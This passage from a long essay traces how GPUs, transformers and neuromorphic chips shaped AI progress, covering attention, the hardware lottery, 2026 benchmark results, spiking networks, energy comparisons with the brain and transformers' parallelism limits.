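Work on language was harder to divide among processors. In the mid-2010s the best language programs were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents what they have read so far. The network needs the state after word 2 to compute the state after word 3 (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). A 1,000-word text therefore takes 1,000 consecutive steps, however many processors there are. Researchers could train on several texts at the same time, but long texts use so much memory that only a few fit on a chip.

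Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, got rid of this chain with a design called the transformer. It has no hidden state that passes from word to word. In each layer, the program does the following for every word:

1. It multiplies the numbers that represent the word by three learned matrices, which gives three new lists called the query, the key and the value.
2. It compares the word's query with the key of each word in the text by multiplying them number by number and adding the products. This gives a score for how relevant each word is. Dividing by the square root of the key's length keeps the scores from becoming too large.
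3. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the scores become shares that add up to 1.
4. It adds up the values of all the words in proportion to their shares.

With the queries, keys and values of the whole text in matrices Q, K and V, this is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key and softmax is step 3. Suppose the program is processing "bank" in "the river bank", and the three words have scores of 0, 2 and 1. Raising e to these powers gives 1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the shares are 9%, 67% and 24%. Most of the new representation of "bank" comes from "river", which helps to distinguish it from a bank that lends money.

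Within a layer, the calculation for one word doesn't need the result for any other, so a GPU can process all the words at once. A language model learns by predicting each word from the words before it, but during training the whole text is in memory. To keep the model from using later words, the program sets their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a share of zero. A single pass through a 1,000-word text then yields 1,000 predictions to learn from. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) notes that this parallel calculation is equivalent to processing the words in sequence. The gain is smaller once the model is trained, because it still writes its answer one word at a time.

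The disadvantage is that attention compares every word with every other, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. For n words, each represented by 512 numbers, an attention layer does roughly n² × 512 operations, while a recurrent layer does n × 512². With 50 words, that is about 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for the recurrent layer. With 5,000 words, it is about 13 billion for attention and 1.3 billion for the recurrent layer. The transformer can still be faster on a long text, because a GPU can do much of its work at once.

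Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model on eight Nvidia GPUs in three and a half days. It beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by two points on a standard measure of translation quality, and training it took less than a third of the computation used for the closest competitor.

*Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) credits this parallel training with making it practical to train language models on huge amounts of text. The larger model of 2017 had about 213 million weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion three years later. Money and better chips also mattered, but an older recurrent network would have left many of those chips idle until the previous word had been processed.

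The transformer is in one respect less like a brain than the recurrent networks it replaced. A recurrent network processes a sentence in order and updates a running summary of it, much as a person does when listening. The transformer compares all the words at once, which suits GPUs well.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Her main example was neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but large networks became practical only with GPUs, which had not been designed for neural networks.

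The experiments above support her. Coates's team rearranged its network to suit a GPU. Two common forms of attention need similar amounts of computation in theory, and Vaswani's team used the one that ran much faster with existing matrix-multiplication programs.

Hooker also gives capsule networks as an example of an idea that may have lost for this reason. Researchers designed them to be better at recognising objects from new angles and representing how parts make up a whole, but they use operations that are not plain matrix multiplications. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs, so researchers can't easily test how well a large one would work. Building a chip to suit them would be risky, because by her figures a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million. She lists neuromorphic chips among the risky designs that struggle to attract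 funding.

She exaggerates some of the history. Training networks with many layers on ordinary processors alone was expensive, but Google did it in 2012 with a nine-layer network, so she is wrong to write that it simply was not possible. The 2013 experiment used three machines, each with eight processor cores and four GPUs, but she says it needed only two cores and four GPUs.

The lottery argument makes the success of GPUs weaker evidence that brain-like hardware is useless. Companies have spent far more on GPUs and their software than on neuromorphic chips, and a generation of researchers has selected algorithms that run well on GPUs. Nobody knows what spiking networks could do after a similar effort, but the argument gives no reason to think they would do better. An idea can lose because it had the wrong hardware or because it was worse, and it is hard to tell which from the result alone.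 The TrueNorth project had generous funding and its own chip, yet the chip worked best with methods from conventional networks.

Hooker doubted that larger networks alone would get much closer to human intelligence. She cited an image network that had almost twice as many weights as another but was only slightly more accurate, at 80% compared with 78.8%. She compared relying on larger networks to building a ladder to the moon. Six years later, her view looks too pessimistic about what large networks can do, although companies have also changed how they train them.

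### What the models of 2026 can do

The leading models still run on descendants of the same chips. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to its 2024 technical report. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said it had trained the model on Nvidia's GB200 systems and used them to run it. Google uses its own Tensor Processing Units, which are digital chips specialised for matrix multiplication. Companies publish less about their newest models, but none has announced a leading language model trained on neuromorphic hardware.

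ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well a model copes with unfamiliar problems. It places the model in simple games without explaining the rules or the goal, and people can solve all of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the test in September 2026 with two different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the model's highest reasoning setting:

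| Harness | What carries over between moves | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | notes the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Provider Adapter | the model's hidden reasoning, with long histories condensed | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra scored 99.9% with the second harness and a slightly lower setting, and it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in December with a provider's harness.

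The first harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the second shows what Astra can do with a memory system designed for it. The gap between their scores matters more for the hardware claim than either score alone. The weights were the same, and presumably the chips were too, so the 36-percentage-point difference came from the surrounding software.

ARC Prize also observed that Astra described the games in logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that a network might succeed by implementing a symbolic system. Astra's behaviour looks a little like that, but its written notes are weak evidence of how the network works internally.

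METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. In November METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models were still improving fast at the skills needed for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

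Machines in some factories can now sort objects by sight and touch, the kind of skill that Moravec found hard to program. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This is one well-defined job, and it requires much less than the general dexterity of a child.

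### Is this human-level intelligence?

Neural networks are less impressive at ordinary work than on tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that rank highest on Epoch's own capabilities index.

The technologist Ramez Naam thinks that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites figures from inside OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that its models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

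Reliability is a large part of the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of analysing spreadsheets and reports, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best model scored 54 on a test of factual recall with a scale from −100 to 100. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted.

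Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks become unreliable when a case differs from their training examples. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI. He wants to combine networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. Yann LeCun considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine *Alliancy* reported the same month. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world and favours networks that learn to predict events from video and other sensor data.

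If Marcus or LeCun is right, companies are building the wrong programs, but neither view implies that they need different chips. The symbolic reasoning Marcus favors would run on an ordinary processor, and LeCun's group trains its networks on GPUs.

Forecasts also depend on how AGI is defined. In a survey of AI experts published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Under the survey's definition, a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

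ARC Prize uses a different standard, the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work, and EconoTimes (2026) points out that success at ARC's games does not show whether Astra meets that definition.

The models of late 2026 do better than almost everybody at some intellectual tasks, such as advanced mathematics, but worse than a competent employee at others, so they do not match people across the whole range.

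### The two versions of the hardware claim

No conventional computer has clearly reached human-level intelligence, so the record does not strictly refute the claim that such computers cannot do so in principle. But most of the examples that once made this claim plausible no longer hold. In 1990 the Churchlands could point to object recognition as something that animals did easily and computers did badly. Dreyfus could say that computers had no way to learn which features of a situation matter. Neural networks running on conventional chips can now recognize objects, learn which features matter, and work out the rules of a new game.

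A defender could instead point to the remaining failures, such as unreliable answers and misunderstood requests. These are evidence about hardware only if they persist when the software improves. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is a reason not to assume they will, because someone who saw only the lower score might have blamed the hardware for a problem with Astra's notes.

Progress since 2012 has weakened the in-practice version more. Companies did build the huge, power-hungry GPU clusters that Versace and Chandler had warned about, and the results were useful enough to justify the cost. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Mowshowitz notes that people can use GPT-6.2 Astra for $20 a month. Conventional chips are evidently fast and cheap enough for most intellectual tasks. The in-practice version could still be true for robots that have to carry their own batteries, or for abilities the models still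 lack, if those abilities need far more computation than anyone can power.

The connectionists said that a machine doing one operation at a time would be too slow in practice for tasks like vision. That part of their case has held up well, since the successful machines do thousands of operations at once. But a GPU's circuits follow a common clock, carry out the same instruction in large groups, fetch most of their data from separate memory chips and send no spikes. In practice, the networks have needed parallel hardware but, so far, none of the other features of a brain that neuromorphic engineers copy.

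## 2018–2026: what brain-like chips do well and what they have not done

Brain-like chips have improved considerably since TrueNorth, but no leading AI model is known to run on them. The main designs today copy different features of the brain.

| | What it copies | What it leaves out | Largest system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (Intel, 2021) | spikes, memory beside computation, connections that can change while the chip runs | analog signals | 1.15 billion neurons |
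| SpiNNaker2 (Dresden and Manchester) | many small processors that exchange spikes | special circuits for neurons, which are software | designed for over 5 million processor cores |
| NorthPole (IBM, 2023) | memory beside computation | spikes and learning | 288 chips |
| Peking University chip (2026) | memory that also does the computing | large networks | one chip |

Loihi 2 is the closest to TrueNorth, but its spikes can carry a number, so a unit doesn't need many time steps to signal a value such as 0.62. In 2024 Intel put 1,152 of these chips into Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven, for Sandia National Laboratories. It uses at most 2,600 watts. Intel says it supports 128 billion synapses, or about 110 per neuron, compared with over a thousand per neuron in a human brain. Matching the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 Hala Points and 2 megawatts.

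Intel suggests using the system for video, speech and wireless signals. Intel also reported 15 trillion operations per second per watt on a conventional neural network, about five times an H100's peak. But Intel had removed nine-tenths of the test network's connections, and only a tenth of the units were active at a time. Both conditions favour a chip that skips inactive units. Loihi 2 is still a research chip, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*.

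NorthPole comes from Dharmendra Modha's group, which built TrueNorth, but unlike TrueNorth it does not use spikes. Its 256 cores do the same matrix multiplications as a GPU, with all the weights in memory on the chip. In 2023 the group reported that NorthPole classified 25 times as many pictures per joule as a GPU made with a similar manufacturing process. Each chip has only 224 megabytes of memory, so a language model has to be spread over many chips. In 2025 IBM described a 30-kilowatt rack of 288 NorthPole cards that ran three copies of a model with 8 billion weights, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-3 has.

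The Peking University chip uses memristors, which Hewlett-Packard had planned to use for MoNETA. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reports that it stores data and computes in the same array. The memristors are a phase-change type, according to Yu (2026) in *China unveils memristor chip for real-time neural dynamics*. Their conductance drifts after being set, which normally spoils the stored number, but the Peking team used the drift as part of the calculation. Newsbeast's *Κινεζικό έξυπνο τσιπ χαρτογραφεί τον εγκέφαλο 478 φορές ταχύτερα* reports that the chip reconstructs the folded surface of a brain in under half a second, 50 to 478 times faster than systems with Nvidia's A100 GPU. The A100 dates from 2020, and the result is for a single medical-imaging task.

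### One piece of cortex on many machines

Such claims are hard to compare when every team chooses its own task. Neuroscientists do share one test, the model of the about 80,000 neurons under one square millimetre of cortex, which SpiNNaker first ran in 2018. van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, explain that this is the smallest network in which neurons have both a realistic number of synapses and a realistic chance of being connected. Larger pieces of cortex are less densely connected, so they are relatively easier to simulate. Researchers check each machine's accuracy by comparing how often, how irregularly and how independently the neurons fire.

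The table shows each machine's speed relative to living tissue and its energy per synaptic event, which is one spike arriving at one synapse. A nanojoule is a billionth of a joule. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

| Year | Hardware | Speed | Nanojoules per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cluster of ordinary processors, most efficient setting | 4.6 times slower | 5,800 |
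| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 20 times slower | 4,400 to 5,900 |
| 2018 | One GPU | 1.8 times slower | 470 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, improved software | equal | 600 |
| 2022 | Two computers with ordinary processors | 1.9 times faster | 480 |
| 2023 | One newer GPU | 3.7 times faster | 74 |
| 2023 | 35 FPGAs (neuroAIx) | 20 times faster | 48 |
| 2024 | One FPGA | 1.3 times faster | 21 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore IPUs | 22.7 times faster | 13 |

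Most of the figures up to 2023 come from *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025). Small differences in the last column mean little, because some teams measured whole systems and others only the chips. For the same 2022 run on an IBM machine made of FPGAs, *Constructive community race* gives 284 nanojoules and *NeuroRing* (2026) gives 783.

SpiNNaker did badly at first because its designers had planned for one-millisecond time steps, and this model needs 0.1-millisecond steps. At 200 million clock cycles a second, each processor had 20,000 cycles per step in real time. The team allowed 400,000 to ensure every processor finished its work, as Oliver Rhodes and colleagues explain in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*. Loading the model also took ten hours, according to Knight and Nowotny's *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*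 (2018). Their single GPU was faster than both SpiNNaker and the cluster, and used as little as a fourteenth of the energy.

Rhodes's team then divided the work among SpiNNaker's processors differently and, in 2019, ran the model at the speed of living tissue. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) cites this as the model's first real-time run. GPUs reached real time two years later, even though their chips had features about a tenth as wide as SpiNNaker's.

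Making features a tenth as wide fits about 100 times as many transistors into the same area. Senk and colleagues found that the speed of processors and GPUs on this test rose roughly in line with transistor density. If SpiNNaker's speed did too, a version with modern transistors could run 100 times faster than living tissue. This is a good argument for its design, but it is an extrapolation, and the comparison has no result for SpiNNaker2 yet. Messages between chips would also speed up less than the transistors. Steve Furber, who designed SpiNNaker, co-wrote the paper.

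The fastest full-size run, reported in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, used Graphcore's IPUs, the machine-learning chips with memory next to each core. The Jülich team arranged their 5,888 cores in a grid of 16 rows and 368 columns. Each row handles the spikes from one group of neurons, and each column stores the synapses onto another group. The program works as follows:

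1. When a neuron fires, the program sends its number to the 368 cores in its row.
2. Each core looks up about ten of the neuron's synapses in its own memory.
3. It adds their weights to running totals for the receiving neurons.
4. The cores in each column combine their totals, so that every neuron gets its full input.

The IPUs can run other neuron models after a few seconds of recompiling. Analog BrainScaleS-2 chips have 131,072 synapses each, so the full model's about 300 million synapses would require more than 2,000 chips.

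Adding chips does not always make a simulation faster. With eight IPUs instead of four, the simulation slowed to 15.6 times the speed of living tissue. The neurons need so little arithmetic that the extra communication took more time than the extra cores saved. Neuroscientists would like to run the model at 100 times the speed of living tissue to study learning, which leaves one microsecond for each step. A message between computers can take 0.5 to 5 microseconds. One GPU program starts four routines in each step, each with a delay of at least 2.5 microseconds, so it can't run faster than about ten times the speed of living tissue. The steps have to happen in order, so more processors cannot shorten these delays.

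BrainScaleS avoids these delays because its analog circuits do not calculate in steps. In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) ran a small version of the model at the machine's usual speed, 10,000 times that of a living brain, and covered a year of activity in 53 minutes. They reported energy use below 12 nanojoules per event. But this version had only 7,712 neurons, with about 300 synapses each instead of almost 3,900, and the test is difficult because of the full model's dense connections. Short experiments also gain little from the speed. The wafer simulates ten seconds of brain activity in a millisecond, but changing the settings, running the experiment and reading the results takes about ten seconds.

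Senk and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 760 femtojoules (millionths of a nanojoule) per synaptic event in a real brain. By those estimates, the IPUs use roughly 17,000 to 690,000 times as much energy. The model does no useful task and its synapses never change, so these results concern the energy used to imitate brain tissue and don't show how much intelligence would require.

### A drone with a spiking network

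Low power matters most for machines that carry their own energy supply. In *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (2024), Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues at Delft University of Technology steered a small drone with a spiking network on Intel's first Loihi chip. The drone's camera pointed at the floor, and each pixel sent a signal only when the brightness it detected changed.

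1. The vision part of the network has five layers with 28,800 neurons. It receives signals from the four corners of the picture and estimates how the floor is moving across each.
2. A single layer turns these estimates into commands for thrust and tilt.
3. A conventional flight controller adjusts the motors to carry out the commands.

The vision part learned from camera recordings without labels. During training, the program shifted the recorded signals back along the estimated motion. If the estimate was right, signals from the same edge lined up and made a sharp picture. The control layer learned in a simulator, where an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varied the weights and kept the versions that flew best.

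The real drone could hover, land and fly sideways, even while turning. The chip ran the network 200 times a second. It used 0.94 watts when idle and only 7 to 12 milliwatts more when running the network, so idle power made up about 99% of the total. According to the university, a small GPU ran the same network about 25 times a second and used 3 watts, of which 1 watt was idle power. Including idle power, the GPU needed roughly 25 times as much energy for each run.

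The GPU had to run a spiking network, though, and a conventional network designed for the GPU might have done better. The saving also makes little difference to a drone of this size, because its motors use much more power than either chip. It would matter more for a robot the size of an insect. The drone's network also assumed a flat, motionless floor, had not learned to avoid obstacles, and did not learn while flying. The experiment is strong evidence that neuromorphic hardware can be useful for fast, simple control, but the task requires far less than general intelligence.

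### Why spiking networks are hard to train

A small change to a weight usually doesn't change whether a spiking neuron fires, so the slope of the neuron's output is zero except at the threshold, where the output jumps. Backpropagation multiplies errors by this slope, and multiplying by zero erases the information needed to correct the weights.

A surrogate gradient is a smooth substitute for this slope that the program uses only during learning. The neuron itself still either fires or does not. Esser's team used such a substitute for TrueNorth, and Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019) explain the general method in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*. One possible substitute is

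slope = 1 / (1 + |V − threshold|)²

where V is the neuron's voltage in millivolts. Suppose the threshold is 10 millivolts and V reached only 9.8 when the neuron should have fired, so its output was 0 instead of 1.

1. The substitute slope is 1/1.2², or 0.69.
2. With an error of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the program raises the weight of a synapse that has just received a spike by 0.5 × 1 × 0.69, or about 0.35 millivolts.
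3. The next time the same spikes arrive, the voltage reaches 10.15 millivolts and the neuron fires.

If the voltage had been only 2 millivolts, the slope would have been 1/9², or 0.012, and the weight would hardly have changed. So the method mainly adjusts neurons that were close to the threshold. Following a substitute slope often works well in practice, though it does not guarantee that the error will fall.

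Spiking networks are also hard to train because a neuron's voltage depends on earlier spikes, so the program has to pass errors back through every time step as well as every layer. If the network runs for 100 steps, the program normally has to store 100 sets of voltages and work back through them in order. The same kind of step-by-step dependence made recurrent networks slow to train. Researchers usually train spiking networks on GPUs, or train a conventional network and convert it to a spiking one.

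Some neuromorphic chips can adjust a synapse using only local signals, for example by strengthening it when one neuron fires just before another. This suits small corrections during use. But adjusting a synapse deep in a large network also requires information about how it affected the final answer, and researchers have not found a local rule that trains large language models as well as backpropagation does.

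### Spiking language models

SpikeGPT, which Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues published in 2023, has up to 216 million weights. It keeps a running summary of the text, whereas a transformer compares every word with every other. A running summary suits neurons that hold a voltage over time. The team estimated that on suitable hardware the model would need about a twentieth of the operations of a similar conventional model, but they ran it on GPUs.

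In 2025 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described much larger models, called SpikingBrain, with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. They adapted an existing conventional model and trained on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. In the smaller model, about 69% of the possible signals were not sent. The team also reported that it began answering over 100 times sooner when given a text of 4 million tokens (words or parts of words). That improvement came mainly from a form of attention that needs less computation and does not require spikes.

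The same year, Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2. In their preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as conventional models on a small GPU and used half the energy. GPT-3, however, has about 470 times as many weights. No published spiking model has matched the leading conventional models, and the largest spiking models still depended on GPUs for training.

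### The energy argument

A brain runs on about 20 watts. The GPUs that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model, up to 16,000 chips at 700 watts each, could draw 11.2 megawatts, as much power as 560,000 brains. But this compares one person's thinking with training a model that many people will use.

Meta reported about 31 million GPU-hours for training this model, or roughly 22 gigawatt-hours at full power. In *More than MACs* (2025), Wilkie Olin-Ammentorp of Argonne National Laboratory compares training with human learning. He counts the whole body's 100 watts, because people use their bodies to gather the information they learn from. A person then uses 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, so Meta's GPUs used about as much energy as 1,000 people do in that time. Counting only the brain's energy raises the figure to about 5,000 people.

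Training is therefore much less efficient than human learning. But a company trains a model once and can then copy it for everyone, while each person has to learn separately. The human figure also leaves out the energy used during the brain's evolution.

A trained model can be energy-efficient to use. People speak about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia GPUs, counting two tokens per word, and found that the models used less energy. He counted all of the brain's energy use toward speech, even though the brain also handles vision and controls the body, because a person can't switch those functions off. The comparison doesn't account for the quality of the words, and a model that writes thousands of hidden words before a short answer uses far more energy per word of the answer.

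The result also depends on many people using the model at once. A model with 100 billion weights of one byte each fills 100 gigabytes, so it needs two H100 chips. Each can read about 3.3 terabytes a second, so together they take 15 milliseconds to read all the weights for one token. At full power this costs 21 joules, or 42 joules per word, seven times the figure for a person. If 50 people use the model together, the chips can read each weight once for all of them. The cost of reading falls to less than a joule per word for each person, although the arithmetic still costs extra. In general,

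energy per token = m + k/b

where b is the number of users served together, k is the energy for loading the weights and m is the additional energy for each user. Larger groups also mean longer waits between words.

A robot that must respond to its own surroundings cannot easily share its chip with 50 others. It may also need to learn from what just happened, which current models do poorly. Olin-Ammentorp therefore advises neuromorphic engineers to work on cheap, dense memory and on learning during use, instead of more efficient arithmetic. He estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes. The largest memory among the 170 AI chips and systems he surveyed was 288 gigabytes, less than 1/200 of the lower estimate.

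Computer arithmetic is no longer so far behind the brain in energy efficiency. He estimates that a brain does between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. Most of the machines in his survey fall below that range, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers come close to the lower end or exceed it. An H100 multiplication uses less than a picojoule (a thousandth of a nanojoule) at peak speed, while a synaptic event in the IPU simulation used 13 nanojoules. The simulation has to find scattered weights, deliver spikes and wait for other cores, which takes far more energy than the arithmetic.

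*The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), a preprint without peer review, argues that such costs make GPUs structurally unsuitable for simulating a whole brain. It has three arguments:

- **Wiring:** A brain fills three dimensions, while a chip is nearly flat. In a solid block of N units, the number of connections that can cross the middle grows as N^(2/3), but on a flat chip it grows as N^(1/2). The shortfall is a factor of N^(1/6).
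- **Memory traffic:** If 86 billion neurons each fire once a second and reach 7,000 synapses, and each update moves 8 bytes, the simulation moves 4.8 × 10^15 bytes a second. This is as much as 1,400 H100s can deliver at best.
- **Energy:** The whole system would need between 60 kilowatts and 6 megawatts.

Some of the preprint's numbers are wrong. For 86 billion neurons, N^(1/6) is about 66, but the preprint gives 660. It also lists the H100 at 10^13 operations a second instead of about 10^15, which makes the energy used for arithmetic look about 100 times too high. The preprint's energy range is still plausible, because memory access uses most of the energy. At the preprint's figure of 640 picojoules for each memory access, 10^14 accesses a second would take 64 kilowatts. At the IPUs' 13 nanojoules per event, 10^14 events a second would take 1.3 megawatts.

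These hardware requirements are high, but a large laboratory could meet them. Scattered memory access might raise the number of GPUs needed from 1,400 to between 14,000 and 140,000, and Meta has already used 16,000 for one model. The preprint presents its barriers as minimum requirements, not as proof that simulating a brain is impossible. It does not claim that such a simulation would be enough for general intelligence, and it allows that language models may not need brain-like hardware. Its argument therefore supports special hardware for simulating brains, but an AI company that does not simulate one can avoid most of these requirements.

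### Mortal computation

In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton thought that AI might save much more energy by giving up the ability to run the same program on any suitable machine. He called ordinary digital computation "immortal" because a program's knowledge survives if one machine breaks. He proposed a "mortal" alternative in which the learned weights work only in the device that learned them.

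An analog device can multiply by letting a voltage drive a current through a conductance, because the current equals the voltage times the conductance. The currents add up in a shared wire, as in Mead's circuits, so if the voltages represent activity and the conductances represent weights, the total current represents the weighted sum. Such a device could use cheap, imprecise parts and avoid converting every signal into digits. But no two devices would behave alike, so each would have to learn weights suited to its own parts, and those weights would be of little use on another device.

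Backpropagation works poorly on such a device because it needs an accurate description of what every part did. Hinton's forward-forward method does not need that description. It runs the network forwards twice, once with real data and once with false data, such as a picture of a 7 labelled as a 3. Each layer adjusts its own weights so that the sum of its squared activities is high for real data and low for false data. For instance, if a layer has two units with activities of 2 and 1, the sum is 5, and training aims to raise that sum if the data is real.

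On handwritten digits, the method's error rate was about 1.4%, similar to backpropagation's, but it needed about three times as many passes through the training data. It also did not generalise quite as well as backpropagation on several small problems. Hinton ran these tests on conventional computers, and the results were not yet evidence that an analog device could learn what a large language model learns.

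A mortal device can pass on what it has learned only by teaching, a process called distillation. Given a picture, a teacher network might assign 90% to "cat", 9% to "dog" and almost nothing to "truck". A student network adjusts its weights until it gives similar answers. The percentages are more informative than the label "cat" alone because they also show which things look alike, but they still convey only a little of what the teacher has learned.

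By 2023 Hinton had come to think that digital systems had the advantage. In a lecture at Cambridge that May, *Two Paths to Intelligence*, he compared people sharing knowledge through language with copies of a digital model sharing it directly. If a thousand copies start with the same weights and read different books, each can work out how its weights should change, and all of them can then apply the average of those changes. Every copy gains some of what the others learned. People can't do this because their brains are wired differently, so a change in one person's synapses wouldn't carry the same knowledge into another's brain.

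He estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights can exchange 1.6 × 10^13 bits in one update, as much as 160 billion sentences. This exaggerates the difference in useful knowledge, because much of an update is redundant or noise. But the advantage does not depend on the exact ratio, and it helps explain how a language model can learn from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

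Engineers can also transfer some knowledge to an imperfect device if they can set its weights and then continue the training, as Schmitt's experiment with BrainScaleS showed. However, they would have to repeat that training for every wafer, and they could not simply average the weight changes from two wafers with different faults.

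## 2022–2026: step-by-step reasoning and whether architecture affects control

A transformer passes every word through a fixed sequence of layers. A 60-layer model runs through the same 60 layers to produce its next word, whether it is adding 2 + 2 or working out where a chess piece stands after a thousand moves. Each layer can process all the words of a text at once, which is why transformers train so well on GPUs, but making the layers wider does not add more sequential steps.

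### The parallelism tradeoff

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. They showed that a circuit of threshold gates with a fixed number of layers can reproduce everything the transformer computes. A threshold gate turns on if at least a set number of its inputs are 1, much like a unit in the staircase network. A longer text may require more gates in each layer, but never more layers.

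The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. This is realistic, because 20 bits are enough to number the positions in a text of a million words, and chips usually calculate with 32 bits or fewer. Showing that a particular problem is too hard for a transformer also requires the conjecture that shallow circuits cannot solve everything an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, no transformer can solve every system of linear equations exactly in one pass.

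Merrill and Sabharwal's limit applies to exact answers on inputs of unlimited length. A real model might still solve every case short enough to come up in practice, or get close enough to the right answer. The proof also does not cover models that read back their own output, as chatbots do. More speculatively, Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and called this the parallelism tradeoff.

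### Five people and a thousand swaps

Researchers often test the limit by asking a model to track five things that change places. For example, five people might start in rooms 1 to 5 and swap rooms in pairs.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ann and Ben swap | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben and Cara swap | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ann and Cara swap | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
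| Dan and Eve swap | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The order of the swaps matters. If Ben and Cara had swapped before Ann and Ben did, Ann would have been in room 3 after two swaps instead of room 2. So a network can't find the answer by counting how often each name appears, which would be easy to do in parallel.

But a machine can also work out the result in parallel. The first two swaps together send Ann to Ben's old room, Ben to Cara's and Cara to Ann's. A machine can combine every neighbouring pair of swaps like this at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The same method shortened the doorbell camera's count.

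The number of rounds still grows with the list, so any fixed number of layers is eventually too few unless there is a shortcut. A shortcut exists for four people or fewer, but nobody knows of one for five or more, and most experts think there is none. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) adds that a computer can convert any task in a large family of tracking problems into this one, so a shortcut here would work for all of them.

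### Writing down the steps

A model can get around the limit with a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. After each swap, it can write the new list of rooms. Each new list depends only on the previous list and one swap, so the model can compute it in a few layers. Because the model reads each word back as input, every word it writes gives it another full pass through its layers.

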